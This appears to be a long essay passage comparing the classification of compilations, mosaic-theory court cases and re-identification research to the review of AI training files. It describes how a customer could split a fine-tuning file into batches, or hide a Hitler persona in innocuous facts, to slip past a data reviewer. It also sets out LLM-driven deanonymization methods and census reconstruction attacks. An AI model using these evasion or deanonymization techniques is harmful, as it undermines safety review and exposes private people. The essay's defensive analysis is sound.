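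Language models make the Navy's concern more pressing because they can search large numbers of unclassified files for connections. ISOO (2026) issued a notice in March on using AI with classified and other controlled information. It prohibits staff from entering such information into internet-connected or otherwise unapproved systems, and it advises agencies to consult their security and technology officials. The notice states that AI systems can manage and manipulate information at scale, but it gives no guidance on compilation, such as what an employee should do when a thousand unclassified records go into one system. The general rule in section 1.7(e) still applies, because the notice directs agencies to follow the whole order.

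The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), by its director, Michael Thomas, described it as the source of the classification rules. The paper is about the panel that hears final appeals against classification decisions. Decisions about compilations can also be appealed, which weakens one practical argument for judging items separately. But the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline.

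### Combat ratings, report titles and a list in date order

The court cases show how hard it is to tell whether a secret exists only in a compilation or is already contained in some of its items. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for the Army's four ratings of each of its 168 major combat units. As Quist recounts, an Army regulation plainly stated that the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The Army replied that the regulation referred only to the raw data behind the ratings, and that the list was in any case a sensitive compilation.

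The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings. It noted that requesters could avoid the compilation problem if different people each asked for one unit's ratings. The Army answered that it would have noticed such a scheme early and refused the requests. The appeals court sided with the Army, relying on sworn statements by three generals that the Army had always considered the information classified. It also accepted that the full list was a compilation with an "added factor" of sensitivity.

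Quist finds the argument about an added factor unconvincing, because readers can deduce the Army's combat potential from the individual ratings. But that potential would probably still meet the test in Obama's order, since overall readiness matters to an enemy and one unit's ratings don't reveal it. The better reason to discount *Taylor* is that the Army changed its regulation immediately after refusing the reporter, and classified each unit's ratings as Confidential. It ended up following the keystone principle, presumably because the trial court was right about separate requests.

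*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987) concerned bulletins that listed military research reports every two weeks. The department had lost a similar case in 1976, when a trial court ordered it to release every unclassified title in the bulletins' indexes. This time the appeals court accepted the compilation theory, that information harmless in itself could do harm in context. But it sent the case back for further findings, including whether many of the entries appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries. Section 1.7(e) doesn't mention public availability, but it matters a great deal in practice, because classifying a list achieves little if a foreign analyst can reproduce most of it in a library.

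By the time the case returned to the trial court, the department had replaced the bulletins with a publication that left out some of their contents. The Committee argued that the department could therefore separate the sensitive parts of the old bulletins too, and asked for the rest, but the court refused. The Committee's argument seems strong. If removing certain details made the new publication safe, much of the secret was probably in those details. The case would then be closer to Quist's misjudged item than to a secret found only in the whole.

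The clearest example of unclassified items revealing a secret when read together is a 1978 case about the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy and defense. Someone requested the number and exact titles of two series of its memoranda issued since January 20, 1969. The Council compiled a list but refused to release it because some titles were classified. The requester then asked for only the unclassified titles, and the Council refused again. Its staff secretary stated that all the unclassified titles together would show a foreign analyst which issues gravely concerned the United States and how the government reacted to world events.

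The list was in date order, so a reader could match a new study to events abroad that month. The court upheld the classification of the entire list, but left the requester free to seek another document with the unclassified titles in "scrambled" sequence and edited form. Shuffling keeps every title but removes the link with events, so if a shuffled list would be harmless, the secret was in the order. Shuffling may not have satisfied the Council, though, because the list would still show which subjects the Council studied.

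Order also mattered in *Brennan Center for Justice v. Department of State* (2017), which the Department of Justice cites in its guide. The State Department argued that someone familiar with American diplomacy could predict with high certainty which country was missing from a gap in an alphabetical list, and the court agreed. For example, if a list had one blank between Norway and Pakistan, Oman is the only member of the United Nations that would fit. An official can explain this inference in a sentence, and a judge can check it against a list of member states.

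### Claims that nobody can disprove

Most mosaic claims are harder to check. Agencies began to use the theory more aggressively after the September 11, 2001 attacks. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, Pozen (2005) called the theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, overbroad and open to abuse. Pozen urged judges to examine mosaic claims more closely, while acknowledging that precedent was against this.

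Jaffer (2010) wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* that few people dispute that insignificant facts can become significant in combination. The controversy is over the government's use of this observation to justify withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that people would otherwise keep private. Each use needs a further argument that the combination is likely enough and harmful enough to outweigh what the public loses.

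The charge of unfalsifiability is serious. When an agency says that an adversary could combine a withheld document with other information and learn a secret, the requester can refute this only by reading the document, knowing what the adversary knows, and showing that no combination reveals anything important. The requester can do none of these. Pointing out that the document looks trivial doesn't help either, because the theory predicts that it will. In *Billington v. DOJ* (1998), a trial court held that the result of combining the pieces doesn't even have to be self-evident.

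The government argues, according to the Department of Justice, that predictions of harm are always somewhat speculative and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess them, because intelligence officials see "the whole picture" while a court sees a few documents. Judges have therefore asked only whether the agency's explanation is logical and plausible. One appeals court wrote that "little proof or explanation is required beyond a plausible assertion" that the information is properly classified.

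This is a good reason for judges to be modest about their predictions, but it doesn't answer Pozen's objection. A mosaic claim is nearly always plausible, because almost any fact could be useful to somebody, so a plausibility standard filters out very little. Section 1.7(e) could filter out more if judges required officials to say, in private if necessary, what relationship the compilation reveals, because a claim that specific could turn out to be false.

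Courts have since moved slightly in that direction. The FBI used to withhold all "search slips" and "processing notes", the internal records it creates when it answers requests for information, if they were less than 25 years old. It worried that a skilled requester could combine these records to work out what it had lawfully withheld. In *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), a trial court rejected this blanket policy. But in 2017 the same judge, Randolph Moss, allowed the FBI to withhold such records case by case, as Lawfare reported. According to the official summary of the 2017 ruling, the slips were "part of a complex mosaic" relating to ongoing operations in an area of domestic terrorism that had attracted a staggering number of requests. The judge described the FBI's burden as modest.

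The 2019 appeals decision that recounts Webster's article went against the FBI, but it gives critics limited help because it did not establish a stricter test for claims that harmless records form a mosaic. The requester wanted records about the mosaic theory itself. According to the official summary of the appeal, also titled *Shapiro v. DOJ*, the judges reversed a ruling in the FBI's favor because the FBI had not adequately justified its determinations, including its treatment of files that it had first listed as relevant. The reversal required the FBI to explain its handling of the request.

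### How much location data is too much?

In surveillance law, people under investigation use the mosaic theory against the government. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. Anyone may watch a car on a public road, so following one trip isn't a search. But in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that tracking a car by GPS for four weeks was a search, because the pattern of someone's movements reveals far more than any single trip.

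In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against the police in this case because they had physically trespassed on the car. Five justices, in separate opinions, also accepted that the tracking invaded privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of location records from a phone company. It left open whether a shorter period would be acceptable.

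Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected to the mosaic theory in a 2012 article. If one observation is lawful and a large collection isn't, courts have to say when the collection becomes too large, and Kerr argued that the theory gave them no workable rule. They also have to decide which observations to count together, for example when two agencies each watch the same person for a week. Police need the answers in advance to know when to apply for a warrant.

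The Supreme Court took up this problem in June in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained data from Google on phones near the bank, including two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, held that obtaining the data was a search.

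Kagan raised questions much like Kerr's. She asked whether the line falls at two hours, six hours or a day, and whether an officer facing a six-hour limit could take the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then ask again from 12:30. Counting records instead of hours wouldn't help much. The phone records in *Carpenter* gave about 101 locations a day, or roughly 700 a week, while Google's service recorded about 720 in one day, with much greater precision.

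Kagan took these difficulties as a reason to protect even a small amount of location data. According to the opinion, the Fourth Amendment has never applied only after an intrusion "goes too far". In the silo puzzle, Quist preferred to publish the whole list, whereas the Court in effect chose to protect every item. The law firm Stevens & Lee suggested that the decision may in practice end the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law, while Just Security called it a modest extension of *Carpenter* that mainly removed the time limit.

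However, the majority was still concerned about a different collection, everything the police could have asked for. Part of its reasoning was that police could choose any two hours from a database covering all of a user's movements, so the brevity of the extract offered little protection.

Treating every item as protected works less well when single observations are plainly lawful. In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026), Matthew Tokson welcomed the result but criticized the Court for suggesting that duration should never matter. A police officer may photograph a house from the sidewalk. A hidden camera on a utility pole that records the same house for months is much more intrusive, though each frame shows roughly the same thing as the officer's photograph. A rule for single images would have to either forbid the photograph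 or allow the camera. Tokson's example is probably the best argument for judging collections, and it doesn't depend on knowing exactly when the camera has recorded too much.

### What a reviewer of training data would have to show

A company that rejects a whole training file could follow the structure of section 1.7(e). The reviewer would name the pattern, explain why it is unacceptable, and show that the individual examples don't already reveal it. This would give the customer something specific to dispute. The size of the file wouldn't be a sufficient reason, just as the volume of data on Navy networks doesn't show that combining it reveals anything secret.

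The 90 biographical facts pass this test easily. They are all true of Adolf Hitler, and few companies would knowingly accept a file that trains a model to adopt his persona. But each fact is also true of many other people. A reviewer could check this by showing readers one fact each and asking whom it describes. If they rarely name Hitler, but readers with the whole file usually do, the link to him is a property of the collection.

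The economics answers are harder to judge, and the outcome depends on how the reviewer words the pattern. If the pattern is "right-leaning economics", a knowledgeable reader can find it in a single answer about consumption taxes, so the file fails the requirement that no single item reveal it. If the pattern is "every answer comes from the same school", no single answer reveals it, because a reader can't tell from one answer what the other 199 are like. The second wording seems closer to a developer's concern, since a developer would have no reason to object to one such answer in a varied file. But a reviewer who may choose the wording can describe almost any repeated feature as a property of the set, much as the Army described its readiness as an added factor.

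A version of the scrambled list can limit this. The reviewer could replace half the right-leaning answers with left-leaning answers to the same questions, which removes the uniformity without changing the remaining answers. If the reviewer would accept the mixed file, the objection was to the collection, and the customer knows how to fix the file. If the reviewer still objects, the company should identify the answers it dislikes and judge them individually.

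The reviewer must also explain why the pattern is unacceptable, which is less obvious for economics than for Hitler. A free-market think tank might want a right-leaning assistant and say so. A company that permits this can't reasonably reject the file for its slant alone. It could object if the customer had described the file as neutral training in economics, or if the model would answer questions about criminal justice for people who didn't know how it was trained.

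Customers could also divide a file to avoid review, just as the trial court in *Taylor* suggested requesters could divide their requests. Someone might submit the 200 economics answers in four batches of fifty and train the same model on each in turn. A company that reviewed each upload separately would never judge the full collection the model learns from. To do that, it would need to keep the earlier batches, review them together with the new one, and decide how far back to look.

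Even then, a reviewer who follows section 1.7(e) can reject a file only for a pattern that somebody can describe. A file that changes a model for reasons nobody can describe would pass, however large the change.

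## The case for measuring combinations: re-identification and k-anonymity

Officials who classify a compilation have to describe what it reveals, but privacy researchers can often count how many people fit a combination of details instead. If only one person fits, the combination identifies that person almost as well as a name would. Researchers turned to counting because the item-level rule in privacy, deleting everything on a list of identifying details, left many people recognizable.

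American health law still contains such a rule. Under the Safe Harbor method of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital may treat records as de-identified once it removes 18 kinds of identifier. TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* lists among them telephone numbers, email addresses, licence plates, full-face photos and, finally, any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital may keep only the year of a patient's birth and usually only the first three digits of the postal (ZIP) code.

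Safe Harbor's second condition is that the hospital must have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or in combination with other information, to identify a patient. The federal health department (HHS) explains what counts as such knowledge in its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). A hospital can probably meet the condition without ever looking for revealing combinations. The department concedes that some risk remains even when a hospital applies the method properly, according to JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*.

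### Twenty-eight bits

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data that contained no names but gave each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2000) recounts in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* that the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, cost twenty dollars and gave the same three details next to each voter's name.

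A little arithmetic explains why three details can be enough. A fact that is true of one person in N carries log₂ N bits of identifying information, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among 340 million takes log₂ 340,000,000, or about 28.3 bits. If people were spread evenly, the three details would carry:

- sex: log₂ 2 = 1 bit
- birth date, over a 78-year lifespan: log₂ (365 × 78) ≈ 14.8 bits
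- ZIP code, with about 33,000 in use: log₂ 33,000 ≈ 15.0 bits

The total is 30.8 bits, which is more than enough in theory. But real populations are uneven. A university town, for example, has far more 20-year-olds than 70-year-olds. Cook puts the total at 29.7 bits in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*.

Even a surplus of bits doesn't make everyone unique, because some people share a combination by chance. In another post, Cook considers a ZIP code with 25,000 residents and 56,940 possible combinations of sex and birth date. The chance that nobody else there shares a given resident's combination is

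(1 − 1/56,940)^24,999 ≈ 0.64

so about a third of the residents have at least one double, although there are more than twice as many combinations as people.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date. This famous figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, and could not explain the difference from Sweeney's figure without more detail about her methods.

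The counting rule in Sweeney's working paper probably accounts for much of the difference. Sweeney divided each ZIP code into age groups and counted everyone in a group as unique if the group had no more people than there were possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24 there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations, so the rule counts everyone in a group of 4,380 as unique and no one in a group of 4,381. If birth dates fall at random, about 37% of the people in either group are unique. Most Americans lived in groups below the limit, so the rule mostly overcounts. Golle instead calculated how many people would share a birth date by chance.

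Golle also found that only 0.2% of Americans were unique when the year of birth replaced the full date, and that a typical person under 50 then shared all three details with about 200 people. This is a point in favour of Safe Harbor, which removes the day and month. Golle notes that Sweeney's results informed American standards for health privacy, so counting combinations had some influence on the item-level list.

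### Film ratings and phone records

Removing a list of identifiers works best when the publisher can guess what outsiders know. Netflix, then a DVD rental service, could not guess this when it released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers in October 2006. It was offering a million dollars for a better way to recommend films, and it assured contestants that it had removed all identifying information.

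Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, measured how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find the right record. They drew a record at random, copied a few ratings and dates from it, added errors, and compared the result with every record in the release. Obscure films counted for more than popular ones:

weight of a film = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it)

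A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000. The program reported a match only if the best candidate scored clearly higher than the second best.

The program could single out 99% of records using eight ratings and their dates, even when two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. These tests used fragments of the Netflix data itself. The researchers also tried the program on public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb and found two very strong matches. They could not confirm these matches and presented them as a proof of concept.

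Removing a list of identifiers would not have prevented this, whatever the list contained. Hundreds of subscribers typically gave a film the same rating, so a single rating doesn't identify anyone. What outsiders know also varies by subscriber. One subscriber may have told a colleague about a western, and another may have told a sister about a documentary. The publisher can't delete every film that a subscriber might have mentioned.

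Location data has the same property. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving an hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. Blurring the data helped little. Uniqueness fell only as the tenth root of resolution, so data ten times coarser would lose only about a fifth of its uniqueness. A later study from the same group, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, reported that people can still be singled out in larger populations. Its model generates artificial location records from how active people are, when they use their phones and how often they visit each place.

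### k-anonymity on a table of patients

If rare combinations are the danger, a publisher can remove them by making the table k-anonymous, so that every record shares its combination with at least k−1 others. Sweeney's paper illustrates this with a table of twelve patients that lists each one's race, birth date, sex, ZIP code and medical problem. Every patient in the table is unique.

The publisher first decides which attributes an outsider might know, here everything except the medical problem. The publisher then makes those attributes coarser, for example by reducing birth dates to years and dropping the last digit of the ZIP code, and counts the patients in each group that shares the same values.

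| Race | Born | Sex | ZIP code | Patients | Medical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | M | 0214* | 2 | shortness of breath, chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | F | 0213* | 2 | hypertension, hypertension |
| Black | 1964 | F | 0213* | 2 | obesity, chest pain |
| White | 1964 | M | 0213* | 3 | chest pain, obesity, shortness of breath |
| White | 1967 | M | 0213* | 2 | chest pain, chest pain |
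| White | 1965 | F | 0213* | 1 | hypertension |

No other row matches one white woman's, so the publisher deletes hers. The remaining eleven rows form a 2-anonymous table. Someone who looks for a Black woman born in 1964 finds two rows and can't tell whether she has obesity or chest pain.

The two white men born in 1967 are less well protected, because both their rows list chest pain. An outsider who knows that one of them is in the table can't tell which row is his, but still learns his diagnosis. k-anonymity only limits the chance of picking the right row to one in k. A publisher can also require several different diagnoses in each group. This helps, but an outsider who can rule some of them out may still be left with only one.

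Two safe tables can also be unsafe together. Suppose a white man born in 1964 attends two hospitals for the same long-term condition, and each hospital publishes a 3-anonymous table. The first table puts him in the group above, with chest pain, obesity and shortness of breath. The second puts him in a group with obesity, asthma and diabetes. Someone who knows that he attended both hospitals for this condition compares the groups:

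{chest pain, obesity, shortness of breath} ∩ {obesity, asthma, diabetes} = {obesity}

Both hospitals applied k-anonymity correctly. A larger k makes such an overlap less revealing on average but doesn't rule it out, and the second hospital can't check for it without seeing the first hospital's table.

K-anonymity is hardly usable for data like the Netflix ratings. Almost no subscriber's record closely matched another in the dataset, so to make records identical, a publisher would have to delete most of what made the data useful.

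### Unique people who stay anonymous

Several experts think the famous attacks have made people too pessimistic. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones, the health-data researcher Khaled El Emam and the law professor Jane Yakowitz have all argued that the practical risk from properly de-identified data is much lower than the headlines suggest. Yakowitz also stressed how much the public gains from open research data. *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, similarly called Sweeney's work important but not an indictment of de-identification.

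Their first argument is that the famous attacks often involved poorly protected data. This is clearly true of Weld's records, since Safe Harbor would have removed his full birth date and five-digit ZIP code. It is less convincing for film ratings, because Safe Harbor has no category for a distinctive taste in films, unless one stretches its catch-all category to cover it.

The second argument is that being unique is different from being identified. An attacker also needs a list that contains the right person's name. The Cambridge voter list had 54,805 entries in a city of nearly 100,000 people, so an unregistered neighbour could have had the same details as a man who was unique on the list. Barth-Jones made this objection about Weld. *Estimating the re-identification risk of clinical data sets*, from El Emam's group, therefore measures how many records an attacker could match with certainty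 against the whole population, rather than how many are unique within the release.

A later test by Sweeney's team supports both sides. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that 579 volunteers in a genetics project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex in profiles without names. The team named 241 of them (42%), and the project confirmed that 97% of those names were correct if nicknames counted. So the matches an attacker makes with public records could be highly reliable, but most volunteers stayed anonymous.

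The high success rates in some other studies depend on generous assumptions about what data the attacker has. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, an algorithm matched about 95% of adults in one survey from their movement records and demographic details, after the researchers removed protected health information. But it matched some days of the survey to other days of the same survey, whereas a real attacker would need named movement records from another source. When the only demographic details were age and sex, the success rate fell to 32%.

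Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tried to settle the argument about missing people with a calculation. They imagine an insurer that publishes records of 1% of its customers. An employer finds exactly one record that matches an employee, and the insurer replies that it could belong to any of the customers it left out. To test this defence, the researchers built a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each attribute is and which attributes tend to occur together. If p is the probability that a random person has a particular combination, the chance that nobody else in a population of n people shares it is

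chance of being unique = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

They tested the model on 210 populations for which they had the full data. When trained on a 1% sample, it was wrong about roughly one in fifteen of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique.

For Weld, the model gave a 58% chance of being unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. The second number is higher because a match can be correct even when somebody else shares the same details. Barth-Jones therefore had a point, but it would not have held if the records had also mentioned that Weld had five children, because the match would then have been 99.8% certain. With 15 demographic attributes, the model estimates that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. This is not the share who could be identified in practice, because an attacker would still have to know all 15 attributes and the name that goes with them.

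### Language models as investigators

Language models have considerably weakened another argument the critics could make, that most attacks took skill and patience. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gathered data on 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A model with web search correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and gave 25 wrong names. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

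In a second test, the researchers tried to match LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the confidence threshold so that 99% of accepted guesses were right, their method found 45.1% of the matches, and an adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. They warn that people who link their accounts publicly may be easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

Language models do not always outperform older methods. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix test with pools of 1,000 subscribers. From two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original algorithm and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. The more worrying result came from search histories that AOL released in 2006. The researchers chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or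 interests, and a model with web access traced 10 of them to specific people whose identities the researchers could corroborate. In the case they describe most fully, no single clue identified the user.

Anthropic provided a more recent test by publishing 1,250 interviews about work and AI with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the participants in 24 interviews with scientists and identified 6. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. That percentage is a better guide to the average participant, because the higher rates apply to scientists who described their own research, some of it public. None of these counts is certain, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the names.

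Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so that they knew the right answers. They tested defences on 143 that at least one model had already solved. One defence was software that masks names, places and organizations, the closest equivalent of Safe Harbor for text. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a time span.

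Replacing identifying attributes with plausible false ones worked better than masking. On average, the models identified 75.1% of people in the original interviews, 62.0% after masking, and 34.2% after replacement. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. Wen and Li conclude that protection has to target combinations of attributes instead of named entities alone.

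Three of the models could identify between 15% and 28% of the 822 people without web search. Pretraining had already given these models the auxiliary information.

### Personal data in one office, anonymous data in another

If identification depends on what information the reader has, the same table can be anonymous to one reader and not to another. The EU's highest court accepted this in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the Board replaced their names with random codes that only the Board could trace back to them. The Board then gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor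 objected that the Board had not properly informed the people who wrote them.

The court ruled in September 2025 that coded data is not always personal data for the recipient. Whether it is can depend on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The Board still had a duty to inform people, because Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) notes that this duty applies when an organization collects their data, whatever a later recipient can do with it. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the EU's general privacy law defines personal data the same way, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

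The ruling is sensible, but it makes anonymity less permanent. A recipient who could not have traced a comment in 2018 might now be able to do so by having a language model run a few dollars' worth of web searches. The same comment would then become personal data for that recipient.

For training data, the recipient is the base model. A file might point clearly to one persona if the model has learned the relevant biography, but to no particular persona if it hasn't. A developer who measures combinations therefore has to do so for the specific model being trained, and repeat the measurement when a newer model replaces it.

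### Counting attributes in a training file

A reviewer could start by labelling every example with attributes such as its subject, its tone, the position it favours and any facts about the speaker. Each label may look ordinary by itself, so the reviewer would then count combinations of labels across the whole file.

This would work well on the 90 biographical facts that together describe Adolf Hitler. Suppose each fact is true of one person in a hundred, so it carries about 6.6 bits. If the facts were independent, six of them would carry 40 bits, more than the roughly 37 needed to single out one person among everyone who has ever lived. Real facts overlap, since most people born in Austria also speak German, but 90 are still far more than enough. A reviewer could search for people who fit all of them and treat a single match as a warning, but not as proof of a problem, because the model may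 have learned nothing about an obscure person who happens to fit the facts.

The same count would miss the economics answers. Each right-leaning answer resembles the other 199, so by the standard of k-anonymity it is safely hidden in a group of 200. But the resemblance is a problem here because, like the two men who both had chest pain, the members of the group share one sensitive value. The reviewer therefore also needs to measure variety within each subject. To pass, a file would need answers about taxation from several schools of economics.

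Splitting a file into batches could defeat the count of biographical facts, because each batch might fit thousands of people even when only one person fits all the batches.

Measuring combinations depends on choosing the right attributes. OpenAI's moderation check, for example, had no category for schools of economics. A reviewer can add one now that an experiment has shown it matters, but the Netflix case suggests that no list will be complete. Any film could identify somebody, and a model could have learned during pretraining to link almost any repeated feature of a training file to something else. A clean result is therefore evidence only about the attributes the reviewer counted.

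Longer lists also produce more false alarms. Fifty yes-or-no attributes form 1,225 pairs, so if one pair in a hundred looks suspicious by chance, a harmless file will set off about 12 warnings.

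## The case for a guarantee that does not depend on what readers know: reconstruction and differential privacy

A reviewer who counts combinations still has to guess which details outsiders know, and Netflix guessed wrong. Some computer scientists concluded that publishers should stop guessing. If nobody can list everything readers know, protection has to come from how the publisher produces the release and hold for every possible reader.

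The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024), a report on combining data from several sources, gives another reason for such a guarantee. Older methods measure the risk of each release separately, so they don't show an agency the combined risk, the same problem that arose with the two hospitals' 3-anonymous tables.

### When a refusal is an answer

Query auditing, an earlier defence, records every answer and refuses a new question if its answer, together with the earlier ones, would reveal one person's value. Suppose a company lets researchers query its salary database, but only about groups. A researcher asks for the total pay of the ten people in one office, then for the total of the nine who aren't the manager. Subtracting the second answer from the first would give the manager's salary, so the software refuses the second question.

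The refusal can itself reveal something. Suppose the researcher asks for the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Cal, and the answer is $90,000. The researcher then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Ben. If that is also $90,000, the software can answer, because the researcher still can't tell who earns it. If it is lower, the answer would show that Cal earns $90,000, so the software refuses. But a researcher who knows this rule can infer the same thing from the refusal.

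The software can avoid this by ignoring the true answer and refusing whenever any possible answer would expose someone. The researcher can predict such a refusal, so it reveals nothing. But the software also refuses when the true answer would have been harmless, and it still can't account for what Ben says at lunch or detect that two researchers are pooling their answers.

### Reconstructing a table from its totals

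Even a fixed set of published totals can expose individuals. Suppose a clinic has four patients and publishes how many in each group of three have diabetes:

| Group | Patients with diabetes |
|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 2 |
| Ann, Ben, Dee | 1 |
| Ann, Cal, Dee | 2 |
| Ben, Cal, Dee | 1 |

No single row reveals anyone's diagnosis. But the counts add up to 6, and each patient appears in three rows, so two patients have diabetes. The first row includes both of them and leaves out Dee, so Dee doesn't have it. The third row also includes both and leaves out Ben, so Ben doesn't have it either. The two patients with diabetes are therefore Ann and Cal.

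The clinic could publish slightly wrong counts instead, but Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors don't protect the data if there are enough counts. The privacy consultant Ted explains in *Research highlights* that anyone who publishes many reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset allows an attacker to reconstruct part of it.

The simplest version of the proof is short. Suppose a publisher gives a count for every possible group of people, and each count is within E of the truth. The attacker looks for any table of yes and no entries that fits all the published counts to within E. Now take the people whose true entry is yes but whose entry in the attacker's table is no. The true count for this group is its full size, and the attacker's count is zero. The published count is within E of both, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to people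 with the opposite error, so

wrong entries ≤ 2E + 2E = 4E

If an attacker has a count for every possible group drawn from 1,000 people, and each count is off by at most 10, the attacker gets at most 40 people wrong. Nobody could publish that many counts, but Dinur and Nissim showed that counts for far fewer, randomly chosen groups are enough if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people (here about 32). To prevent reconstruction, a publisher has to release fewer statistics or make them less accurate.

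### What the 2010 census revealed

The US Census Bureau tried this attack on its own data. In 2010 it counted 308,745,538 people and published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for individual census blocks, which can have a single resident. It had swapped some households' records between locations and relied on the totals to hide the rest. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct individual records.

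A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident. One table gives the resident's race, another gives sex and age range, and a third gives ethnicity. Together they describe a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, software searches for a set of records that reproduces every total. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records reproduces them all.

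The researchers also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution, with most adult ages given as ranges. Removing two of the 34 sets of tables, both of which only count people by race, lowers the number of people in such blocks by 14.3 million, to 82.9 million.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that each gives people different identities. The later calculation answers this objection for the 97 million, but only partly for everyone else. The attack has another weakness, because it recovers the file as it stood after swapping. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74% of the records in that file match the Bureau's records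 for the block before swapping, so the young man in Yankton may live somewhere else.

Other critics argued that the attack did no better than guessing, and they were right about the national totals. When Abowd and colleagues linked their reconstruction to names and addresses from commercial databases, they got the race and ethnicity of 68.5 million people right, but only 41.2% of their attempts were correct. Assuming that everyone belonged to the largest group in their block was correct 45.9% of the time.

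The attack also works on people for whom guessing fails, which answers this objection. About 3.4 million people lived in a block with only one solution, differed from its largest group in race or ethnicity, and were the only person there of their sex and age range. An attacker who already had accurate ages and addresses could try to infer the race and ethnicity of 2.4 million of them and would be right 95% of the time. An attacker who simply assumed they belonged to the largest group would be right 2.5% of the time. With the commercial data, the attack reached only 587,000 such people but was just as accurate. This is convincing evidence of a leak, since the attacker could learn these people's answers only because they were in the census.

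The researchers were employees or contractors of the Bureau when they did the work, so they had an interest in defending its decision to change methods, but they published the programs and public data that outsiders need to repeat the reconstruction. Ted describes later studies in which public statistics could expose facts that may seem more sensitive than race and ethnicity, such as that a young person is transgender or that a family exceeds the occupancy limits of its subsidized housing.

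### A limit on what one record can change

For the 2020 census, the Bureau adopted differential privacy. The publisher uses a procedure M that includes some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such choice,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. Changing one person's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.72 times as likely when ε = 1.

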